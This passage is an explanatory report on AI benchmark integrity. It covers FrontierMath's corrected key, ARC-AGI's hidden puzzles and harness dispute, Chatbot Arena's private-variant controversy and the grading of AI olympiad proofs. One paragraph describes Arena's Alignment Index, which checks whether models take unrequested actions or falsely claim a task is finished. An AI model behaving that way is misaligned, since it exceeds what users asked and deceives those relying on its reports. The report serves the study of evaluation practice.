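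The rise in scores is also some evidence against contamination. A model that had memorised the old answer key would have reproduced its mistakes, earned points for them, and lost those points when Epoch corrected the key. Instead, scores rose across all the models, which suggests that many of them had been giving correct answers that didn't match the old key. This evidence is only indirect, since a model could have memorised a few answers and still gained overall.

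FrontierMath had been in use for about 18 months before Epoch announced the problem. Keeping the questions private may have delayed the discovery, since fewer people could look for faults. Outsiders found many of the faults in SWE-bench Pro because they could read the tasks. OpenAI was the only developer that could compare its own models' answers on FrontierMath with the official ones. If an Anthropic model failed a question, nobody at Anthropic could make that comparison. *Every benchmark is broken*, a post on LessWrong, argues that anyone should be able to report a fault in a benchmark, as programmers do with shared software, but concedes that its proposals for open checking are hard to reconcile with private tests.

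But publishing the problems might have helped less than one would expect. Epoch published ten problems from Tiers 1 to 3 in February 2025. One had a mistake in its statement, which Epoch corrected only in January 2026, after several models had correctly solved the problem as written and been marked wrong. Finding a mistake in such a problem may take a specialist hours, and few specialists will do it unpaid.

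The original FrontierMath paper had already reported a second review of 35 problems, which found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. That review therefore found flaws in at most 23 per cent of its sample, about half the rate that the 2026 audit found. Human reviewers evidently missed a lot. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues argue in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) that this is a general problem, because experts build unstated assumptions into the tasks they write and human checkers can't reliably catch them.

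Secrecy probably slowed the audit somewhat, and the audit probably also had to wait for AI good enough to check the mathematics. The timing fits the second explanation at least as well, since AI agents were also helping OpenAI audit the public SWE-bench Pro that summer. Epoch now reviews other people's tests too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced a programme of benchmark audits in October.

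### Scores on the corrected test

When the new version came out in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 87 per cent on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88 per cent on Tier 4. Anthropic has never had OpenAI's access to the problems, so any advantage that access gave OpenAI wasn't enough to keep it in the lead.

OpenAI took first place back in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these Tier 4 scores:

| Model | Tier 4, corrected version |
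|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% |

The corrected Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so Astra's score means it solved 40 of them. Epoch still withholds at least 13 of the 41 from OpenAI, unless it has since handed over more. Astra must have solved all or all but one of those, so memorised solutions can't account for its score.

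OpenAI didn't say in its announcement who ran this test. It was probably Epoch, because the percentages fit a test of all 41 problems and OpenAI had been given only 28 Tier 4 problems in the original version. According to a note under OpenAI's tables, each score is the maximum at any level of reasoning effort. This is a generous way to report a result, though less so when every model gets the same treatment.

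In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, written for Fortune, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that the score given for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 kept changing. It was 87.8 per cent in the first copy, 78 about three hours later and 83 the next day, and it has since gone back to 87.8. Those scores correspond to 36, 32, 34 and again 36 problems solved, while Astra stayed at 40. For a few hours, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic was twice as large as the one it reports now.

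OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes so that the scores reflected the models people could use. That is plausible, and some of the other changes on the page favoured Anthropic. But OpenAI didn't say which setting had changed Fable 5.1's score by four problems. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI suggested to Forlini that companies should state what changed whenever they revise a score, which OpenAI could have done here in one line.

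Outsiders can check part of Epoch's work, because Epoch publishes its prompt, token limits, harness code and the full record of its runs on the public problems, of which there are now twelve. For the private problems, everyone except Epoch and OpenAI has to take the score on trust.

There are some reasons to trust Epoch. It published o3's 10 per cent score even though OpenAI was its funder. It also published a poor result for xAI, which paid for a test of Grok 4 in July 2025. Grok 4 solved one Tier 4 problem out of 48, although connection failures affected eight of the attempts. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement with xAI and said it publishes all results regardless of performance.

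Epoch is also far more open about OpenAI's role than it was in 2024. The notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that OpenAI funded the test and "has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark", and links to a longer conflict-of-interest statement. "Subset" is accurate but a little vague about the size of OpenAI's share. In the original version, OpenAI had the statements of 94 per cent of the private problems and the solutions to 78 per cent.

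Astra is one problem short of a perfect score on Tier 4, so the tier can do little more to separate the best models. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a newer Epoch benchmark of 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. There was therefore no answer key for anyone to buy when the benchmark began.

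## ARC-AGI: hidden questions held and run by the benchmark's creator

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles that ordinary people can solve, unlike FrontierMath's problems, which are hard for nearly everyone. Until recently, AI models could not solve them. The AI researcher François Chollet created ARC-AGI in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded, now maintains it. The foundation keeps the hidden puzzles, runs the models on them and grades the answers.

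Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, where an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, every shape might fall until it hits something. The model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and a program can check the result. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses simple games without instructions.

### Public, semi-private and private puzzles

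ARC-AGI-2 has a public training set and three sets of 120 evaluation puzzles: one public, one "semi-private" and one private, according to eWeek.

The private puzzles are for a yearly contest with cash prizes. Teams upload their whole system to Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests, and it runs there without an internet connection, so the puzzles never leave Kaggle. Under ARC Prize's 2025 rules, the running leaderboard used the semi-private puzzles. Teams got a score on the private ones only once, after the contest had closed, and had to publish their code first. They therefore couldn't tune a system to the private set through repeated submissions, the way Baidu's team could with ImageNet. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, describes the private set as "theoretically free from leakage".

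OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't hand over their best models in this way. To test one, ARC Prize has to send the semi-private puzzles to the company's servers, where somebody could save them. ARC Prize doesn't send the answers, but this gives little protection because the puzzles are easy for people. In 2024 it paid people about $5 a puzzle to solve them, so a company that had saved all 100 semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 could have bought a full answer key for about $500. The solutions that Epoch withholds for FrontierMath would cost far more to reproduce.

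ARC Prize therefore requires every company whose model it tests to agree to zero data retention, meaning that the company won't store the puzzles. Like Epoch's withheld solutions, the agreement mainly protects against carelessness. It also discourages deliberate copying, because ARC Prize can strike out a company's results and ban it from future tests if it discovers the copying. But ARC Prize's policy doesn't provide for inspecting anyone's servers, and a company can't easily prove that no copy exists without special technical methods. ARC Prize acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time", which is why it calls these puzzles only semi-private.

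*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic released the model in June 2026 with a rule that it would retain users' data. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 scores for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but not for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize may have been more willing to risk exposing the older puzzles, though many other models also lack an ARC-AGI-3 score.

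ARC Prize has two other defences. It releases a new version roughly once a year, and it compares each model's scores on the public and semi-private puzzles. Developers can train on the public puzzles, so models often score higher on them. If the gap between the two scores shrinks over time, the semi-private puzzles may have leaked.

### The o3 preview of December 2024

ARC Prize presented its best-known result on 20 December 2024, at an OpenAI launch event with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that ARC Prize ran a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1 at two levels of computing power chosen by OpenAI. The model produced six samples, or separate tries, for each puzzle in the smaller run and 1,024 in the larger. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent.

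| | 6 samples per puzzle | 1,024 samples per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 semi-private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Cost per semi-private puzzle, as estimated in May 2025 | $200 | $20,000 |
| Cost per semi-private puzzle, current estimate | $26 | $4,560 |

At first ARC Prize gave no cost for the larger run, as Willison (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. The preview had no price of its own, so ARC Prize based its estimates on the prices of other OpenAI models. The May 2025 estimates come from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark's second version. At $200 a puzzle, the smaller run cost $20,000, twice ARC Prize's limit for its public leaderboard, but the same run was well within the limit at $26 a puzzle.

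The gap between the public and semi-private scores shrank from seven points in the smaller run to four in the larger one. A leak can't explain the change, because the same model was answering the same puzzles. Scores near 100 per cent have less room to differ, so comparing the two scores, as ARC Prize does to check for leaks, becomes less informative as models improve.

OpenAI disclosed that it had trained this version of o3 on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles. This was legitimate, since ARC Prize publishes those puzzles partly so that systems can learn from them, but practice with the format may well have raised the score. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without this training, so outsiders couldn't tell how much it helped.

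OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed to ARC Prize that it was a different model from the preview. The Decoder reported that the released o3 scored 41 per cent at low reasoning effort and 53 per cent at medium.

As far as anyone knows, the December scores were correct, but they were a poor guide to the o3 that people could use. In December, ARC Prize confirmed that a particular system, with particular settings, gave those answers to questions it had not seen. To verify a product, a tester has to use the version that customers get, at settings they would plausibly pay for, and test again whenever the company changes it. ARC Prize came much closer to this in April, after the 87.5 per cent figure had been circulating for four months. The drop of 23 to 35 points probably reflects both a different model and much less computing, as with o3's FrontierMath scores.

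### ARC Prize's current rules

ARC Prize chooses which models to test for its Verified Leaderboard. It accepts commercial models only from services with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, reasoning that a company with many customers needs a model that works well in general. This seems somewhat optimistic, since the biggest companies also gain the most from a record score on launch day.

ARC Prize runs each test once. It turns off web search because a search could leak the hidden puzzles, and says it will declare any other tools it allows. It reports costs at retail prices. It publishes its testing code and settings, along with the models' outputs on the public puzzles. Outsiders can repeat the tests on the public puzzles but have to trust ARC Prize's results on the hidden ones.

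Officially, no run on the semi-private puzzles can cost more than $10,000, but ARC Prize has not always kept to that limit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded it on the 55 semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize promised a firm cap for each game. It had also just reworded the prompt and decided not to retest six earlier models, because retesting them would cost about $40,000. Then in September 2026 it published twelve runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each costing at least $17,332, for a total of about $359,000 at retail prices. ARC Prize may not have paid that much in cash, since it can accept free computing credits from AI companies.

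ARC Prize says five AI labs became donors in late 2025 to support the development of ARC-AGI-3. Unlike OpenAI with FrontierMath, these donors get no access to the hidden puzzles. They also have no say in what ARC Prize tests or how. Staff and board members with a stake in a lab must stay out of decisions about that lab's models. A panel of three academics reviews the methods but not every result.

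ARC Prize still depends on developers for early access to their models. It tested Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 at only one reasoning level because of a "short testing window" (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). It must publish results for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's release, and sponsors can't delay publication. But this deadline doesn't apply if the developer never releases the model. ARC Prize's relationship with developers can also look friendly. Its president, Greg Kamradt, praised GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's launch announcement.

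### Scores in late 2026

The first two versions of ARC-AGI no longer separate the leading models well. Ten entries in ARC Prize's results score exactly 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. They may all be failing the same one or two puzzles, either because the puzzles are hard or because the official answers are wrong, but outsiders can't check because the puzzles are hidden. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 95.8 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 93.8. With 120 puzzles and a single run, chance alone could account for those differences.

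The contest results are some evidence that leaks don't explain such high scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's winning system solved 91.25 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 2026, up from 24 per cent for the previous year's winner. The system ran offline, on puzzles that ARC Prize doesn't send to AI companies. If a contest entry can score that high without leaked answers, the strongest commercial models can quite plausibly reach 95 per cent without them.

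ARC-AGI-3 has led to more argument, mostly about the harness. The score compares how many moves a model needs with how many a typical successful human player needed. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent.

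The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, another private test of puzzle games, Opus 5 did no better than Fable 5, within the margin of error. This doesn't show that Anthropic targeted ARC-AGI-3, but a developer can train a model on similar games however well ARC Prize protects the real ones.

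OpenAI thought its own model's score of 7.8 per cent was misleadingly low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarise old material, as its own products do, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

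Both of those scores are from the 25 public games, while the verified 7.8 is from the hidden ones. The settings therefore account for a gain of 25 points, not the whole gap between 7.8 and 38.3. Under the official harness, the model did better on the public games than on the hidden ones, which is a little odd because ARC Prize considers the public games harder. Training on the public games could explain the difference, but so could chance, given how few games there are.

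Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's complaint. He told The Decoder that it was fair to use general settings available to all customers, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. ARC Prize now reports scores from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses each company's own features for preserving reasoning and shortening long conversations.

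| Model | ARC-AGI-3, Standard | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude leads by 11 points with the Standard harness, but OpenAI leads narrowly with the adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's 99.9 per cent run with the adapter cost about $19,000, while its 62.7 per cent run with the Standard harness cost about $26,000. As with Codex on SWE-bench Pro, the adapter scores are probably the better guide for customers, who can turn on the same features.

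OpenAI opened its launch announcement with Astra's 99.9 per cent. The figure was verified, but news reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its own coverage made this mistake. The fair comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large rise in two months. TNW's headline, however, understates the model's contribution. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 per cent on the public games with similar settings, so much of Astra's score must come from the model.

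Other companies report scores that ARC Prize hasn't verified. In August NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent system, built around Claude Opus 5, had reached 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, compared with a "30% model baseline". ARC Prize lists outside systems like this separately in its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where the ARC-AGI-3 scores are self-reported and come from public games. NVIDIA's 100 per cent therefore presumably comes from the public games, while the 30 per cent matches Opus 5's verified score on the hidden games.

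## Chatbot Arena: public voting and privately tested variants

Visitors to Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) write the questions themselves, so the site has no hidden test set to protect. A visitor types any prompt, such as a request for a poem or some code to fix, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, and then learns the models' names. Researchers at Berkeley and their partners launched the site in May 2023. By June 2026 visitors had cast 82 million votes, according to the research firm Sacra.

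The platform runs the models, the public writes the questions and scores the answers, and nobody holds an answer key. LMSYS (2024), the academic group behind the project, argued that constantly adding new questions protects against contamination. This is true, but voters reward what they like, which may not be what is correct. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, noted that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well. Nobody tries to elicit the models' best performance either. Visitors just ask their questions, which in 2025 were limited to 12,000 characters.

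Simply counting wins would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also suits chess and other games. It gives each AI model a rating, R, and picks the set of ratings that best fits all the votes at once, assuming that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A has a rating of 1300 and B has 1200, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to that power is 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56 of their contests, or 64 per cent. The method can also compare models that haven't been paired directly. If B is also 100 points above a third model, C, then A should beat C 76 per cent of the time. Small leads mean little in practice, since a model that is ten points ahead should win only 51.4 per cent of the votes.

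### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, and a version labelled "experimental" took second place on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that many people assumed this was the publicly available version, but when they tried that one, they noticed it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had been winning votes.

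On 8 April LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of its head-to-head results and added the public version to the site to be rated separately. As with the o3 preview on ARC-AGI, the score was probably accurate for a model that customers couldn't get. The platform's 2024 rules already limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use, so LMArena had evidently not checked that the two versions matched.

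### Twenty-seven private variants

A larger dispute began later that month over how developers test models before launch. Arena lets them test unreleased models under codenames. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5 as "summit", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that a few big companies were testing many variants this way and publishing only the best score.

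Their data covered about two million contests, 243 models and 42 developers. The platform's published records left out the private tests, so the researchers wrote a script that visited the site about 150 times a day between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models to identify themselves. Arena discards votes from contests in which a model reveals its identity, so this shouldn't have affected the rankings. In 5,864 contests collected this way, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images.

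A model's answer about who made it is imperfect evidence. Some of the platform's own experimental systems replied that they were ChatGPT, probably because they passed questions on to other companies' models. A model that names Meta may also come from another developer, since anyone can download Meta's Llama models for free and build on them. Seven of the 27 attributions to Meta rest on four replies or fewer. Others have much stronger support, such as a variant codenamed "kronus" that named Llama and Meta in 73 replies. LMArena did not dispute the count of 27 when it responded to the paper.

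Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began investigating the platform after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear unusually rarely.

Singh and colleagues called the testing of many variants an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine variants since January, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI, though some of Cohere's were experiments by Singh and colleagues.

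LMArena was right that the 2024 rules described testing models anonymously and sending the results privately to the developer. But those rules didn't mention testing several variants at once, and LMArena promised in the same reply to state this explicitly in future. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs, so some developers may well not have known they could ask.

### Who gets the voters' questions

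Testing more variants also brings in more data. A developer that runs a model on its own servers sees every question Arena sends there. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers had to rely on public data or request up to 20 per cent of the records involving their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent. All 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7 per cent between them, and 41 fully open-source ones received 8.9 per cent.

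LMArena objected that the true share for open models was 40.9 per cent. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.6 per cent, so the two sides disagreed mostly about which models to call open.

The platform also decides how often each model appears. On their busiest days in the sample, an unreleased Google model and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 each appeared in 34 per cent of contests, while models from the small developer Reka peaked at 3.3 per cent. Each peak comes from a single day with 100 to 152 contests, so luck must have inflated them somewhat, and GPT-4.5 was brand new. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve visitors' experience. Although sensible for a website, this policy is awkward for a test because it gives the leading companies the most data, which can help them stay ahead.

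The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 89 per cent of the fully open-source models and 80 per cent of the proprietary ones. Retirement can distort the ratings because visitors' questions change over time. Questions in Russian, for instance, rose from 1 per cent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. A model that left early keeps a rating based on the earlier mix of questions, which can affect the ratings of the models it was compared with.

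To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training examples taken from Arena, which was 0, 30 or 70 per cent. They compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The three versions won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of the comparisons. In the paper's summary, Singh and colleagues highlight that the last figure is 112 per cent higher than the first.

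LMArena pointed out that no human had voted in this experiment and that ArenaHard's 500 fixed questions are not the live site. Both points are fair, but model rankings on ArenaHard closely match those on the live site, so the result still suggests that Arena data helps models a good deal on Arena's questions.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the improvement is useless elsewhere. In the experiment, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, didn't rise with more Arena data and stayed between 64 and 67 per cent. But practice at answering visitors' requests probably wouldn't improve an exam score much.

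### What picking the best of 27 is worth

Even if all 27 of Meta's variants had been equally good, their ratings would have differed, because each would rest on a limited number of votes. For a model facing evenly matched opponents, the paper's appendix gives the standard deviation of the resulting sampling error as about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 6.3 points with 3,000 votes.

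If the 27 errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the largest will average 2.0 standard deviations above zero. A developer that publishes only the highest-rated variant can therefore expect a rating about 13 points too high. This is the same effect as running the invented chemistry test ten times and reporting the best score.

Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling LMArena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the difference was ordinary noise, since the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. That is correct, but the noise also means a developer can benefit from submitting the same model twice and keeping the higher score.

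The expected gain of 13 points would shrink if the errors were correlated. For instance, if all the variants kept beating the same overrated opponent, their ratings would rise together, which wouldn't change which variant ranked highest. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the expected gain falls to about 9 points (13 times the square root of one half).

Real differences between the variants have a larger effect than luck. If their true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the paper's example value, the best of 27 would score about 42 points above the average variant. Only about 4 of those points would be luck. The other 38 would reflect a real preference among Arena's voters for that variant.

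Much of the argument about numbers concerned the distinction between luck and real differences in quality. In the first version of the paper, a simulation showed that testing 20 variants added about 100 points. LMArena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and mixed up luck with quality. LMArena's own simulation, with 50 identical variants and 3,000 votes each, gave a gain of about 11 points.

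The revised paper reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants of differing quality, based on simulated individual votes, although one summary box still gives 100 points for just ten variants. It also gives a gain of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants, using an approximation that overestimates the gain. The exact answer under the same assumptions is about 14. The two sides therefore differed by only a few points on how much luck adds.

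Where variants really do differ, LMArena argued that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a good argument if Arena's voters like the same things as a model's eventual users, but the Llama 4 episode suggests that they don't always. It also doesn't address the complaint about fairness. In the example above, a company with 27 entries gains 38 real points by learning what the voters like, while a rival with one entry gains nothing. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different variants of a larger Cohere model, they scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlapped slightly, so some of the 38-point gap may have been luck.

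Retesting the chosen variant before publishing its score would remove the effect of luck, but not the advantage of choosing from 27 variants. If Arena discarded the old votes and collected new ones, the 13 points in the first example would disappear on average. If it combined 3,000 old votes with 3,000 new ones, about half of those points would remain. LMArena correctly replied that the bias fades as new votes come in, but launch-day headlines use the early score.

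Willison was disappointed that the platform's first public response did not address the cherry-picking. He wanted a footnote on the top-ranked model saying how many variants its developer had tested and what scores the variants the developer dropped had received.

### New rules after the dispute

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to ban the withdrawal of scores and to set a public limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time. LMArena did neither. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, revised in mid-2025, stated that all developers could test several variants. LMArena did start a public list of retired models, as they had asked, and promised to release every vote behind the leaderboard from July 2025.

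Arena later changed its rules to address the Llama 4 problem. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) requires a developer that wants a score at launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena also marks a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough votes have come in after release.

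Chatbot Arena doesn't specify how many votes are enough or whether old votes still count. A model can get a rating with as few as 1,000 votes. With that many, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would be rated about 22 points too high.

The latest rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let a developer withdraw an unreleased model and receive its test results privately. Once Arena begins testing a public model, however, the developer can't stop Arena from publishing the score. Up to 80 per cent of contests may include an unreleased model. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside some 400 public models.

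Arena says that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data". But it now describes that data as "a fraction" of what it collects, and its rules no longer include the promise to release every leaderboard vote. Outsiders can check the method and recalculate ratings from the released votes, but they can't find out how many variants a developer tested and dropped before a launch.

### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

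In 2024 LMSYS wrote that the project's only funding was gifts of money and computing credits with "no strings attached". According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), the project became a company in April 2025, the month of the Llama 4 episode. That September it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and other businesses a detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's visitors. Its annualized revenue was $30 million in January 2026 and $100 million by June.

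Sacra reports that Arena's customers pay according to how much testing they do. Arena therefore has a financial reason to welcome more tests, which makes a strict limit on variants less attractive. Its published rules don't specify whether developers pay for the private tests that come before a leaderboard score.

LMArena (2026) announced in January that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Felicis and the University of California's investment office. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the company raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures. Both firms had already backed developers that Arena ranks. Khosla invested in OpenAI in 2019, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025.

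Along with the October funding, Arena launched an Alignment Index, which ranks models on how they behave as well as how much people like them. It measures whether a model takes actions that nobody asked for, attributes statements to the wrong source or falsely reports that it has finished a task. In the first ranking, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. In its announcement, Arena said that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use, and that it was starting to take on this role.

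Arena would find it hard to favour a customer by miscounting public votes, at least if it published all of them. It has more freedom in setting the rules, such as how many variants a company may test, how often each model appears and how much data each developer gets. It has even more discretion with the Alignment Index, because someone has to decide which actions count as unrequested.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* has since passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The published abstract keeps the main claims but no longer names Meta, referring only to "one provider" with 27 private variants. Peer reviewers don't inspect a company's records, though, and no independent audit of Arena's private tests appears to have followed. An auditor would need a list of every codename, its developer, its score and whether the developer withdrew it. Arena could publish most of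 that itself once a model is released, without revealing any visitor's questions.

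## Mathematical proofs: self-grading, official grading and machine checking

Grading a proof should depend less on taste than voting for a chatbot's answer, because a proof either establishes its claim or has a gap. Human graders can still miss a gap or forgive a small one. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and mathematicians tried several kinds of grader, from people recruited by the developer to a program that checks every logical step.

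### Two gold-level scores at the 2025 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points, over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had solved five of that year's six problems, for 35 points out of 42. Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) described these as the first gold-level scores by AI systems.

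Both companies ran their own models, but they used different graders. OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted by Willison, that three former IMO medallists had graded each proof independently and settled the scores by unanimous agreement. Google submitted its proofs to the IMO's coordinators, who grade the students' work. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the coordinators applied the same criteria as for students and that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score.

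Students' marks are partly negotiated. vEnhance (2025) describes the process from a coordinator's side in *IMO 2024 and 2025*. Before the exam, the coordinators write a scheme that sets how many points each kind of partial progress earns. Afterwards, they read the scripts and agree on marks with each country's team leader, who makes the best honest case for the students. The schemes are confidential, so OpenAI's graders presumably worked without them.

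A complete proof earns seven points under any marking scheme, so the missing scheme matters only if one of OpenAI's proofs had a gap. Losing even one point on any of the five problems would have reduced the result to silver, because 35 was the lowest score that earned gold, according to Scientific American.

Both companies published their proofs, so anyone who knows enough mathematics could mark them again. In the forum discussion of *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, one reader checked problems 1, 4 and 5 and thought both companies' answers would most likely get full marks. That reader had not checked problem 3, and vEnhance, who helped mark that problem, says its official marking scheme was harsh. OpenAI's score of 35 is probably right, but these spot checks don't fully replace an official mark.

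It is also unclear how closely the official marking followed the usual process. The coordinator whose comments started the forum discussion described company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. In *IMO 2025*, volunteer grader sragavan99 (2025) called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", arguing that consulting a couple of coordinators is very different from the full process. Neither named the company. Dolinar's statement is good evidence that Google's proofs were correct, but it doesn't show whether they went through the same discussion as a student's script.

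Nobody outside the companies checked how the models had produced the proofs. Luong and Lockhart say that the IMO's review did not cover Google's system or process. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that Dolinar said the IMO could not validate how much computing the companies had used or whether people had helped. It adds that models often write several solutions and submit the one they judge best, as some systems do on SWE-bench. Google disclosed that it had given its model a collection of good solutions and some general tips on IMO problems. OpenAI said that its model had no tools or internet access. As far as the forum's readers knew, neither company had published its prompts.

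OpenAI, which arranged its own marking, was the first to announce its result, on Saturday 19 July, after the closing ceremony. It said an IMO board member had given it permission. GDN Online reports that the IMO had asked the companies whose results it certified to wait until 28 July. On Monday 21 July the organisers let the other companies publish, and Google did so that day. A company with a poor result could have chosen not to announce it, whereas the IMO publishes students' scores even when they are zero.

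The minutes of a committee of the informatics olympiad, IOI (2025), record an "immense backlash" at the IMO over the companies' lack of transparency and advance notice, and a wish to keep attention on the students.

In 2026 the arrangements seem to have been clearer, although the details come from the companies. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports that companies worked under a time limit and received the problems only after the students had sat the exam. The Chinese company Xiaohongshu, or RedNote in English, said the rules banned human intervention and that it had submitted its model's proofs to the organisers for grading. RedNote and Huawei both announced perfect scores of 42, which only seven of the 666 students achieved.

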